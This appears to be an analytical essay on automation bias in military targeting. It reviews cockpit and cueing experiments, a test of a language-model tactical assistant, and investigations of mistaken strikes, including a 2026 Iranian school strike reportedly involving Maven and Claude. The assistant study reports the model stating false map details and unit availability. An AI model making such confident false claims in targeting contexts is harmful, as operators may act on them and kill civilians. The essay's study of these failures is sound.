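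Multiple-choice tests also make the task easier by listing the right answer among the options. When Wu and colleagues removed the options and asked for a number, the general-purpose models they tested undercounted in 67 to 90 percent of cases. The estimate of how many people a strike would kill depends directly on the count of people in the compound, so errors that run mostly in one direction are worse than errors that average out.

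An operator also can't judge from a test score alone how far to trust a single description, because that depends on the mix of sites. Suppose that a model correctly identifies 95 percent of military sites and wrongly calls 5 percent of civilian sites military. In the earlier example, 180 of the 300 sites were military, so the model would label 171 military sites correctly and 6 civilian sites wrongly. Almost 97 percent of its "military" labels would be right, which is enough for an operator who requires 90 percent. If the war moves into a city where only 30 of 300 sites are military, the same error rates would produce 28 or 29 correct "military" labels and 13 or 14 wrong ones, so only 68 percent would be right.

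The error rates would probably change too. Combat brings smoke, damaged equipment, poor radio links and vehicles that weren't in the training images, and an enemy who learns what fools the model will do more of it. Bad laboratory results are therefore more informative than good ones. There is little reason to expect a model that confuses left and right in clear peacetime pictures to do better over a battlefield, but one that gets them right may still fail there. An army could learn much more by running its model on old footage of places that investigators later visited on foot, because their findings would provide the correct answers that public tests lack.

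## Experiments on people who decide from machine-made information

A faulty description does less damage if the operator notices the fault. Psychologists have studied for decades how often people notice such faults, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms. They distinguish omission errors, in which a person misses something because the machine didn't report it, from commission errors, in which a person acts on something false because the machine reported it.

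In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues tested how an automated aid affected 80 students monitoring a simulated flight. Half worked from gauges alone, and half also had an aid that announced events. When the aid failed to announce an event that the gauges showed, students with the aid missed it 41 percent of the time, while students without the aid missed 3 percent of the same events. When the aid announced something false, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it and the experimenters had told them the gauges were always right.

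Those students could have caught every error by looking at a gauge, but the operator at the compound has only the text, so these rates may understate the problem.

### "Hostile" or "fire"

Experiments comparing machines that report a state with machines that recommend an action are the closest to the case of a model that describes the battlespace. In 1990 William Crocoll and Bruce Coury trained people to identify aircraft and decide how to respond. An imperfect aid gave some of them the aircraft's status, such as "hostile", and others a recommendation, such as "fire". Both kinds of help improved performance when correct, but when the aid was wrong, people given only the status did better than those given a recommendation.

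Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, found the same pattern among professionals. Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can both cause a stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other can make the stall worse. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 simulated landing approaches, 16 of them with ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed what to do. The displays were right 70 percent of the time.

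Both displays helped pilots when the information was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid. The loss was greater with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), which Sarter co-wrote, gives the stall rates without separating the two displays. Pilots stalled 30 percent of the time with no aid, 18 percent with accurate information and 89 percent with inaccurate information.

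At those rates, an aid that is right 70 percent of the time produces more stalls than no aid:

0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89 = 39 percent

The aid would have to be right about 83 percent of the time just to match the unaided pilots. That figure is probably too low, because pilots may check a more reliable aid less and suffer more from each error.

In a 2007 study, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman had eighteen people play a command-and-control simulation in which they had to choose quickly which friendly unit should engage which enemy. One version of the software supplied information about the units and left the choice to the player. The other three proposed engagements, ranging from a list of options to a single best choice. When the software was right 80 percent of the time, its errors reduced players' accuracy more in the three versions that made proposals. When it was right 60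 percent of the time, errors reduced accuracy in all four. The researchers advised designers who can't guarantee reliable recommendations to give users information instead, or tools for inspecting the raw data.

A 2014 review by Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 such experiments. More automation generally improved routine work but made failures harder to handle, and the harm was most likely once the machine went from analysing information to selecting an action. This supports armies that want models to describe a situation and leave recommendations to people, though it isn't a rule for every case. Bragg and colleagues think a command display may be better when a pilot has to react at once, even at the risk of a wrong action, and a status display may be better when there is more time or a wrong action would be very serious. By that reasoning, a status display would suit an operator who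 has ten minutes to decide whether to approve a strike.

### Why a selective text may lose the advantage

A person who learns only the state still has to choose an action, and will probably look at other evidence while choosing. In both experiments, the machine's report was one of several sources. The simulator used by the pilots with the status display reproduced the shaking that real icing causes in the airframe or the controls, so a pilot whose display reported wing ice could notice if the shaking didn't match. The players in the command-and-control simulation had a map.

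Like the pilots, an operator who reads 120 words about a compound has to choose an action, but that text is the only evidence they can consult. The extra thought that protected the pilots can't lead the operator to check the text against other evidence.

The experimental reports were also very short and covered a question that everyone knew beforehand. A pilot expects the display to show where the ice is, so the pilot knows that this information is missing if the display is blank. Someone reading a paragraph about a compound has no such expectation that it will mention women drawing water, so nothing in the text shows that they were left out. The sighting format, with its fields for size, activity and location, is closer to the icing display in this respect than a model's prose is.

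The line between describing a state and recommending an action can be less clear in the field than in a laboratory. If the rules require an operator to fire on hostile aircraft, "hostile" means nearly the same as "fire". "This site is a suspected weapons store" works similarly for someone ordered to destroy weapons stores. Such a description could do as much harm as a recommendation, even though it looks safer.

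These studies gave people false information, such as telling a pilot that ice is on the wing when it is on the tail, which invites a commission error. They show that people handle a false statement about the world better than false advice. They provide much less evidence about how people handle a description that contains only true statements but omits the important one.

### The nuclear device next to the tank

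Experiments on target cueing come closer to that problem. A cue is a mark, such as an arrow or a box, that directs a person to something the machine has found. For *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (1998), Yeh, Wickens and Seagull put eight Army personnel and eight civilians in a small room with hilly terrain projected on its walls. The participants played scouts searching for tanks, soldiers and land mines. The display marked every tank, half the mines and none of the soldiers.

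One trial in ten also included a nuclear device, within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The display never marked it. The experimenters made the device stand out from the background more than the other targets did and told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else.

Participants found nearly all the expected targets, and marks let them find mines much faster. They missed the nuclear device 28 percent of the time when it was near an unmarked soldier and 47 percent when it was near a marked tank, so marking the tank may have caused the additional misses. All the misses were omission errors, but those near soldiers happened without a mark to distract the searcher, which shows that people miss things they don't expect even when a machine hasn't directed them elsewhere.

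Yeh and colleagues attribute the difference to tunnelling, in which a mark draws attention to one spot at the expense of the rest. The design also allows a simpler explanation. Each trial counted only one object, so someone who followed the arrow and reported the tank had finished the search before seeing what stood next to it. Under either explanation, an operator who finds the suspected weapons may stop searching before looking for a family.

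The scouts could see the whole landscape throughout. In the terms of Parasuraman and colleagues, the machine highlighted some objects and filtered out none. A text that mentions the tank but leaves out the nuclear device filters out the device, so a reader who relied on the text alone would always miss it.

People seem to look around more after they have caught a machine making mistakes. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), 16 military personnel flew a simulated drone and searched for camouflaged targets, with marks that were right either always or 75 percent of the time. The unreliable marks helped less with expected targets but drew less attention away from unexpected ones. Yeh's *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000) likewise reports that people found more unexpected targets beside a marked object when marks were only partly reliable.

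An army that improves the model that describes the battlespace can expect fewer omissions, but it can also expect its operators to be less likely to notice those that remain. The improvement is usually still worthwhile. If a model omits a decisive fact from 20 of 100 descriptions and operators catch half of the omissions, 10 go uncaught. If a better model omits one from only 5 of 100, then 5 go uncaught even if operators catch none.

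### Marks that help

Other experiments on cueing have given much more favourable results. In *Improving target detection in visual search through the augmenting multi sensory cues* (2013), 60 people searched several screens for targets with no cue, a touch cue, a sound cue or both. Compared with no cue, the combination cut omission errors by 86 percent and commission errors by more than 77 percent, and made successful searches over 43 percent faster. Graybeal, a US Army psychologist, worked on a study in which soldiers searched for threats with perfect visual cues, slightly off-target cues or none. The cues helped substantially, though the imprecise ones helped less.

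These results are compatible with those of Yeh and colleagues if one counts misses of marked and unmarked objects separately. In the favourable studies, the machine pointed to the things that people had orders to find, and the scouts also did better on those. The increase in misses appeared only when the experimenters added an important object that the machine didn't mark, so an experiment without such an object can't detect it. An army that tests its describing model by counting how many weapons its operators find could therefore record a large success while the operators miss more civilians than before.

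Studies disagree about whether missed or invented facts do more harm to the person using the machine. In 2007 Stephen Dixon and colleagues found that an aid prone to false alarms hurt students' overall performance more than an aid prone to misses. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, saw a slight trend in the other direction among professional controllers, who tended to do worse with an aid that missed conflicts between aircraft, but the trend was too weak to settle the question. In both experiments, participants could learn from the aid's errors, because a missed conflict eventually shows on the screen. An operator may never find out that a description left out a family, and then wouldn't learn from the omission to distrust the model.

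### When the machine goes first

Machine-made information can also influence which options people consider. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, had 30 airline pilots change routes around bad weather with one of three versions of a planning tool. In the first, pilots sketched a route and the computer worked out the details. The second also let them specify constraints and ask for a route that met them. The third proposed a route automatically.

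In one scenario, a flight-planning tool proposed a poor route because it didn't account for the uncertainty in the storm forecast. Pilots who received this proposal at the start explored fewer alternatives and were more likely to choose the poor route than pilots who had sketched their own, although both groups had access to the weather information. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan routes for a living.

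Choosing a bad route because the computer proposed it is a commission error. Failing to consider a better route is closer to an omission error, although the computer did not hide any information. It proposed a route before people had started looking for their own.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a war game at the US Army War College in July 2025. A team asked Donovan, a tool that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network, for a plan. The first plan looked sound but didn't account for limits on resources. After thirty minutes the players realised that it couldn't work, but one of them still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The mistake nearly lost them the game.

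In another exercise that month, Army strategists had to propose a policy after a Chinese cyberattack. None of their papers mentioned Taiwan, and neither did Donovan. Wilcox and Metcalf blame the tool for failing to suggest it. But the exercise leader had noticed that student proposals had left out Taiwan ever since it dropped out of the news, so the tool may only have failed to correct an omission the students would have made anyway. Neither exercise had a comparison group, and Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence anecdotal. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might well mention Taiwan.

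All these proposals were recommendations. It is less certain that an early description has the same effect, but the mechanism doesn't seem to require advice. An operator who reads "suspected weapons store" before opening the video already has an explanation for the crates in it.

### A language model beside the map

The most direct test of a language model in a tactical task is *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025), presented at I/ITSEC, a conference on military training and simulation. Ten employees of CAE, the company that made the simulation, commanded a drone, a patrol boat, a guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle to protect a secure site from intruders, attacks and hazards. In the easy sessions, five threats appeared one after another over ten minutes, while the hard sessions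 had fourteen, often several at once.

Each participant did both kinds of session with and without an assistant built from three OpenAI models, all now well out of date. The assistant described events and suggested a next step in text, for example that a suspicious person was a lost civilian and a guard should go to help. Participants could ask it questions or ignore it.

| Hard sessions, with fourteen threats | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
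|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Time spent looking at the simulation's map | 386 seconds | 312 seconds |
| Time spent looking at event messages | 92 seconds | 65 seconds |

With the assistant, participants left between two and three more of the fourteen threats uninvestigated. The difference in resolved threats was negligible, and in the easy sessions neither measure changed significantly. Eye-tracking showed that participants spent about a fifth of their time on the assistant's dense text, which cut the time they spent watching the simulation by about a quarter. This may explain why they investigated fewer threats.

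The extra missed threats are an unusual kind of omission error. They occurred because reading took time away from looking. The assistant had access to the whole list, so it didn't cause them by leaving threats out. The operator over the compound, who has only the text to look at, wouldn't have this problem, but it would return if an army put the text and the drone video side by side and expected the operator to follow both.

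The assistant also made statements that could have led to commission errors. It placed the site's main entrance on the north side, where the map shows water. Its list of available units included only one armed unit, but it told a participant who asked for another that more were available. Price and colleagues read the logs and judged most of the assistant's suggestions credible, but they didn't score the suggestions for accuracy, so the experiment can't show how often people acted on false ones.

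Apart from yes-or-no replies to the assistant's offers, participants asked an average of about one question in an easy session and 0.7 in a hard one. Being able to question a model doesn't protect anyone if the commander doesn't do it, and these participants did it least when they were busiest. Price and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too simple to need questions. The participants were also new to the software, which had a rough command-line interface. A trained crew using a polished tool with a current model could do much better, and an experiment on ten people can't rule that out. But it does show that credible text doesn't automatically improve decisions.

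### Nine thousand people and an aircraft

In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published the largest experiment of this kind. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or to an enemy. After answering, some received advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer.

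People with the least experience with the AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. People's readiness to follow the AI also depended on their confidence in themselves, the difficulty of the picture, and whether the experimenters described the adviser as highly competent.

The middle group is worrying for armies because a short course on AI could move an officer from distrust to excessive trust. However, the experiment measures the tendency to make commission errors under favourable conditions. Participants saw the aircraft and committed to an answer before receiving the machine's, whereas the operator assessing the compound receives the machine's output first and may never see the compound.

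Automation bias can persist even when other information contradicts the machine, as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) point out in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. In most of the experiments above, participants had a gauge, a map or a picture that contradicted the machine. An operator who approves a strike after reading the text about the weapons store has no such information, and could make the same mistake without any automation bias.

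### Readers who know that something is missing

Two older experiments without AI deal more directly with incomplete descriptions. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start and asked how likely each was. People who saw the full diagram gave 7.8 percent to "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram without three of its main branches, including the ignition system. The causes on those branches now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to 46.8 percent, but it rose only to 14.0 percent. This group accounted for only about a sixth of what the diagram had left out, although ignition failure is familiar to most drivers. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing.

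In 1996, Lyle Brenner, Derek Koehler and Amos Tversky gave students the arguments of one side or both sides in legal disputes and asked them to predict how a jury would vote. Students who read one side knew that the other existed and could have guessed much of its case. They still leaned towards the side they had read, and they were more confident and less accurate than students who had read both. The bias shrank when the experimenters asked these students to judge the strength of the side they hadn't read.

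The first text about the compound resembles the one-sided version of a dispute. If people behave as these students did, a warning at the bottom that the description may be incomplete would help little, and the operator could well feel more certain than if the text had been balanced. Asking the operator what a family living there would look like from above might help more. Nobody has shown that these findings carry over to targeting, where officers have rules about doubt and more to lose than students do. But the experiments isolate the right problem, which is that a selection of individually acceptable statements can mislead.

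Recent work on AI summaries has mostly concerned low-stakes choices. A 2025 study by Abeer Alessa and colleagues found that summaries often changed the sentiment of the original. It also found that people were 32 percent more likely to say they would buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. This is good evidence that a summary's selection and framing can change a decision. However, the study doesn't separate the effect of leaving facts out from the effect of rewording them, and it tested purchases, which can usually be reversed.

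### The operator's share, measured

Douer and Meyer also used their measure of responsibility, the share of uncertainty about the outcome that the machine's output doesn't remove, in two laboratory experiments. Participants sorted items into two classes with help from systems of varying quality. The researchers calculated the share of responsibility an ideal decision-maker would have, worked out the participants' actual share from their choices, and asked them how responsible they felt.

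All three values agreed closely. The better the system was compared with the person, the less the person contributed and the less responsible they felt. The one consistent exception was that people who were poor at the task relied too little on a much better system, and so took a larger share than the ideal decision-maker would have.

These participants gained responsibility by overruling a machine that was usually right, which made their decisions worse. In this they resembled the operator who refuses strikes by rolling a die.

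The agreement between actual and felt responsibility is more encouraging because it suggests that people can sense when a machine is making the decision for them. But these participants saw the items themselves and could learn how good the system was. An operator who reads a persuasive paragraph, thinks hard and signs may feel fully responsible while making no measurable contribution to the decision.

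### Who took part, and what they could see

Many of the participants were students or other civilians. Trained crews might do better, but the evidence for this is weak. In the experiment by Yeh and colleagues, soldiers and civilians found mines equally well, though soldiers remembered the positions of targets better. With eight people in each group, the experiment could detect only a large difference.

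Professional pilots also make commission errors, in which people act on false automated information. In 1998 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave airline pilots in a simulator a false engine-fire message that the other instruments didn't support. Every pilot who got the message shut down the engine, though they had indicated earlier that such a message alone wouldn't be enough to diagnose a fire. Afterwards about two thirds remembered at least one confirming sign that had never appeared. An operator's honest account of a strike may therefore differ from what the operator saw.

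Training may help more with false statements than with omissions. An experienced analyst can notice that a described vehicle couldn't have crossed a certain bridge, but experience helps much less when the description omits a courtyard. Crews who know the area might still ask who lives there, which civilians in an experiment wouldn't know to do. A student also loses nothing by making a mistake, whereas an officer may fear both killing civilians and letting a rocket crew escape. It isn't obvious in which direction that would change the results.

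The experiments also differ from the operator's situation in what participants could see.

| Experiment | Participants | Main error it could detect | What participants could check the machine against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | Students | Omission and commission | Gauges |
| Sarter and Schroeder | Commercial pilots | Commission | The feel of the aircraft |
| Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman | Volunteers | Commission | A map |
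| Yeh and colleagues | Soldiers and civilians | Omission | The whole landscape |
| Layton and colleagues | Airline pilots | Commission, and options not considered | Weather information |
| Price and colleagues | Company employees | Omission | A live map and event messages |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Adults in nine countries | Commission | The picture of the aircraft |
| Alessa and colleagues | Ordinary readers | Changed emphasis | Nothing while reading the summary |

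People could compare the machine's output with something else in every experiment except one, which was about shopping rather than a military or aviation task. No published experiment appears to have given trained crews a model's description of a possible target, left out a fact that should reverse the decision, and counted the approvals.

In such an experiment, crews would judge recorded sites that investigators later visited, including some where the right decision was to refuse because civilians were there. Each crew would have ten minutes per site. One group would read a description that includes the signs of civilian life, a second would read the same description without those signs, and a third would see only the video. The experimenters would record refusals, confidence and every request for more information. If 60 percent of crews refused with the full description and 40 percent with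 the shortened one, about 95 independent decisions in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. An army could collect that many decisions in a few weeks of ordinary training.

The group with the video matters as much as the other two. If its members missed the civilians as often as readers of the shortened text did, the deadline would be as much to blame as the model, and giving operators the raw feed without more time would not help.

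## Investigations of mistaken attacks

Investigators of a real attack can sometimes compare what the sensors recorded with what the person who ordered the attack was told. Four American attacks that killed civilians allow this comparison, at least in part. In the first three, all the descriptions came from people. The most recent, on a school in Minab, Iran, involved AI software, and officials, journalists and the company that built the software disagree about how much that mattered.

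### An airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas airport, which civil and military aircraft shared. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the plane by radar and recorded the data on tape, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, could check the crew's memories against the recording. The tapes showed the airliner climbing steadily from takeoff until the missiles hit it, inside a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code. But several crew members remembered a plane descending towards the ship and picking up speed, and one had called out falling altitudes over an internal voice circuit. The captain,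 Will Rogers, heard such reports before deciding to fire. Fogarty found that Rogers made the decision three minutes and forty seconds after learning of a possible threat.

The large screens in front of the captain showed each aircraft's position but not its altitude. The correct altitude was available in the same room, as a number on small readouts at the consoles, but someone had to read it twice, some time apart, to tell whether a plane was climbing. The captain, who was also fighting gunboats, learned whether the plane was climbing from what other people called out.

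Fogarty attributed the false reports to "scenario fulfillment". A crew member had briefly picked up a military code associated with Iranian F-14s, possibly from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and reported an F-14. Fogarty concluded that at least one colleague then unconsciously distorted the readings to fit an attack. The airline pilots in Kathleen Mosier's simulator made a similar mistake when they remembered signs of a fire that had never appeared.

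Kristen Dotterway offered another explanation in a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. Two ships had been tracking the airliner under different numbers, and when the system merged the tracks, it dropped the number that the *Vincennes* had been using. It later assigned that number to a distant American carrier aircraft that was descending. Anyone who typed in the old number would have seen the carrier aircraft's correct altitude instead of the airliner's. If Dotterway is right, the crew member's report matched the data on the screen, and checking it against that screen would have seemed to confirm the mistake.

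Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the findings and wrote that nobody could be sure how the false altitude reports had affected the decision. Rogers also believed that the plane was an F-14 and knew that it hadn't answered the ship's warnings.

A program that wrote its description directly from the radar data would probably have reported that the aircraft was climbing, which supports using machine-written descriptions. But if the program had also received the crew's identification of the aircraft as an F-14, it might have reported "F-14 climbing through 12,000 feet", which might not have saved the airliner.

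### From "child" to "adolescent"

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, three vehicles full of Afghan civilians drove through Uruzgan province, some miles from a village where American special forces were operating. A Predator drone followed them for more than three hours. Its crew sat in Nevada, and video analysts in Florida watched the same video and typed what they saw into a chat. The ground force commander, who had to decide whether to attack, was in the village and couldn't see the video, so he relied on the drone crew's radio reports.

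Helicopters then fired on the convoy. Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated for the military, found that they had killed as many as 23 civilians and wounded 12. McHale concluded that the commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles, where they were or which way they were going. The convoy had turned away from the troops, but the drone crew interpreted the turn as an attempt to outflank them. McHale blamed command posts that failed to analyse the evidence, and the crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional reporting".

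The military later released a transcript of the crew's conversations, which makes it possible to follow one fact along the chain:

- The analysts in Florida reported at least one child near a vehicle.
- The drone crew doubted it, and one member complained that the analysts were quick to call out children but not rifles.
- When the question of age came up, the crew settled on about twelve, and on the word "adolescent".
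- The controller who spoke for the ground force replied that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

Age is hard to judge from overhead, so the crew could defend each change of wording. Together, though, the changes turned a reason to stop into a detail about a group of "military-aged males". The crew also wanted stronger evidence of children than of rifles. An uneven standard like this can mislead a commander even if nobody knowingly says anything false, and a model that generates descriptions could learn to apply the same standard.

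The commander could have learned more by talking to the analysts directly, but their chat went to the drone crew. A link from the word "adolescent" to the analysts' original message would have served the same purpose. Neither would have revealed the women in the convoy, because nobody reported seeing any until after the first missiles had hit.

### Eight hours of live video

The team that attacked a car in Kabul on 29 August 2021 had video, unlike the commander in Uruzgan. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. American intelligence expected another attack and had linked a white Toyota Corolla to it.

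Drones followed such a car around the city for about eight hours. The people watching saw the driver stop at a building they connected with the Islamic State and saw men load containers they took for explosives. A missile then killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Ahmadi worked for an American aid organisation. The New York Times later obtained security camera footage from the organisation's office that showed him filling containers with water.

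Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated and found no violation of the law of war. He attributed the attack to execution errors, combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. The video showed a child at the house two minutes before the launch. Said thought this was easy to miss for anyone not looking for it, and recommended assigning someone to challenge the team's assumptions before a strike.

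The team in Kabul watched the video without a summary, but they had already been told that a white Corolla would carry a bomb, and they interpreted eight hours of ordinary errands based on that description. The airline pilots who saw a computer's route before sketching their own had the same difficulty. The team could have noticed the child in the raw feed, but the feed didn't direct their attention to the child or contain the fact about the water.

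The Defense Department accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month, as AP points out in its reconstruction of the attack on Minab. More than four months after that attack, the department's findings were still secret.

### A school recorded as a military site

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. Airwars (2026), a London group that documents civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media gave higher figures.

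The school stood next to a base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once belonged to the base. Satellite images from 2013 show the two in one compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A 2018 image showed brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). A satellite image from December 2025 showed many people apparently playing in the yard, according to Yuan's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), a Chinese state news agency report on CNN's findings.

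American target records still classified the site as military. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the military develop targets, passed "target coding" to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry said this coding labelled the school building itself as a military target, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. Someone who reads only a label like this can't tell when an analyst last checked the building.

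The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that one analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a digital intelligence tool with no link to the official target database, MIDB. Staff reviewed the building several times, but no one corrected the database. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule.

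The published accounts differ on whether anyone disregarded the analyst. Senator Kaine's office wrote in a letter to the defense secretary that the analyst's concerns "were not heeded" and that the military continued to revalidate the school as a target. But the US official who spoke to AP said that word of the discovery hadn't spread far enough between agencies, and that the people developing targets didn't know the building was a school. If the official is right, the concern never reached those people, and better connections between agencies would help more than better discipline in acting on analysts' notes.

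A no-strike list, which names hospitals, schools and other protected places, could have independently revealed the mistake. Wes Bryant, who used to assess civilian harm at the Pentagon, told AP that staff knew the list was out of date and that staff cuts had stopped his office's work on updating it. According to Erfan's account of the Bloomberg report, Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the attack.

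In the invented example of the compound, an aid group's message about displaced families was too old for the search rule to find. At Minab, the useful information was also several years old but correct, while the entry people relied on was older and wrong. A rule that discarded old reports would have discarded both. The target developers needed the newest information about the building from any of the agency's tools, along with its date.

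### The warnings they had and the warning they expected

In July, CNN reported that the software had warned people about old intelligence. Its three sources said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab reported that these alerts were in the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets. According to Yuan, both MIDB and MARS indicated that staff had to update information on Iranian targets before using it.

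Yuan also explains that Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers for targets as the war approached, so analysts first updated those that seemed most dangerous to American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. These can move, which is a good reason to check them first. Analysts left lower-priority fixed sites for later, and the intelligence on some of them, including the site at Minab, was still ten years old when the war began.

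If CNN's sources are right, at least some decision-makers knew that the intelligence might be wrong. Minab would then differ from the compound, where a fluent description gave the operator no reason for doubt. Under the ICRC's commentary, commanders in this position would have had to ask for more information. The main failure would be how people responded to a warning, and a better-written description might not have prevented it.

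But a warning about an entry's age does little to single out a mistaken target. If 400 of the first 1,000 targets carried accurate age warnings, those warnings would give a commander no more reason to look at Minab than at any of the other 399. Many real bases have entries that are ten years old. A warning that a later image shows a playground would apply to few targets, but producing it would require someone or something to examine the image rather than just compare dates.

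In September, Bloomberg reported almost the opposite complaint. As Erfan recounts it, Maven helped staff build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the Minab site, but it didn't.

CNN's report and Bloomberg's can both be true. MIDB and MARS could have marked an entry as old without Maven comparing it with later images or notes. Senior commanders could also have known about the warnings while more junior staff assumed that Maven would catch whatever mattered. Nobody has published enough about the screens each group used to show whether the warnings appeared inside Maven, or whether they were still visible after someone approved an exception.

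If staff skipped a check because Maven gave no alert, they made an omission error, as the students in Linda Skitka's experiment did when their automated aid failed to announce an event. Bloomberg's account doesn't establish that staff would otherwise have checked, and they might have skipped the check anyway because of the pace of the war's first day.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It later added functions for reviewing the intelligence behind a target. Its denial and the staff's account could both be true, because a tool can do everything in its contract while its users believe it does more. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a machine's limits and commanders who overestimate it. The contract might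 show what Palantir promised, but it would not show what Palantir or the Pentagon had told Maven's users.

### Was AI to blame?

In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that they initially considered human error a more likely cause of the mistaken attack than new technology. The Washington Post (2026), which interviewed more than a dozen people in the United States and Israel, similarly reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list.

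Later accounts give the software different parts:

| Account | Reported cause | Reported part of the software |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, March | Outdated targeting data | Officials considered human error more likely |
| AP, summer | An analyst's discovery didn't reach target developers | None reported |
| CNN's sources, July | Commanders bypassed warnings | The databases warned that entries were old |
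| Bloomberg, September, as Erfan recounts it | Old intelligence, cuts to civilian protection and overreliance on AI | Maven didn't flag the problem, as some staff had expected it to |
| Palantir, September | Not its responsibility | No evidence of a fault |

The headline of Erfan's article, that the Pentagon blames AI, goes well beyond this evidence. The article lists reliance on AI as one of several failures. Vedomosti's *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026) likewise summarises Bloomberg's report as attributing the strike to outdated intelligence, late updates of satellite images and excessive trust in AI. People can trust software too much even when it works exactly as its designers intended.

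Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Its sources say officials failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite images, and human analysts missed public information about the school or didn't add it to the database. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, so an internet search could have found this information.

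Semafor is probably right about the search. A current model with internet access, instructed to look for schools near every target, could plausibly have found this one. It's less clear that a model would have noticed the change in the images. In the satellite test by Zhang and colleagues, even the leading agents were much weaker at mapping a change from imagery than at calculating from recorded values. A model that received only the database entry would have had no information about the school. It could have described the site as a "naval facility of the Revolutionary Guard" without qualification, in agreement with its source.

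In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports former officials' view that AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do, while people may have been unable to keep up. This is a poor defence of an organisation that chose the pace. It also leaves open what the systems were programmed to do. If nobody programmed Maven to compare old entries with newer images, it worked as programmed when it gave no warning about Minab.

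No public evidence shows that a model-written description misled anyone at Minab. Claude reportedly helped generate the first day's targets through Maven, so a model may have written something about the school, but none of these accounts quotes or describes such a text, and nobody has reported that a commander relied on one. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, rightly lists Maven and Claude as "alleged" systems in this case. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* relays an account that explicitly blames outdated data and an accelerated, software-supported targeting process, not a language model.

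The public evidence doesn't rule out such a text either. Investigators could settle the question with a copy of what the approving officer saw, the record behind it, and a log of which files the officer or the staff opened. If the officer saw a model-generated paragraph, investigators could then check whether the model had omitted the age warning or never received it.

### The investigation nobody can read

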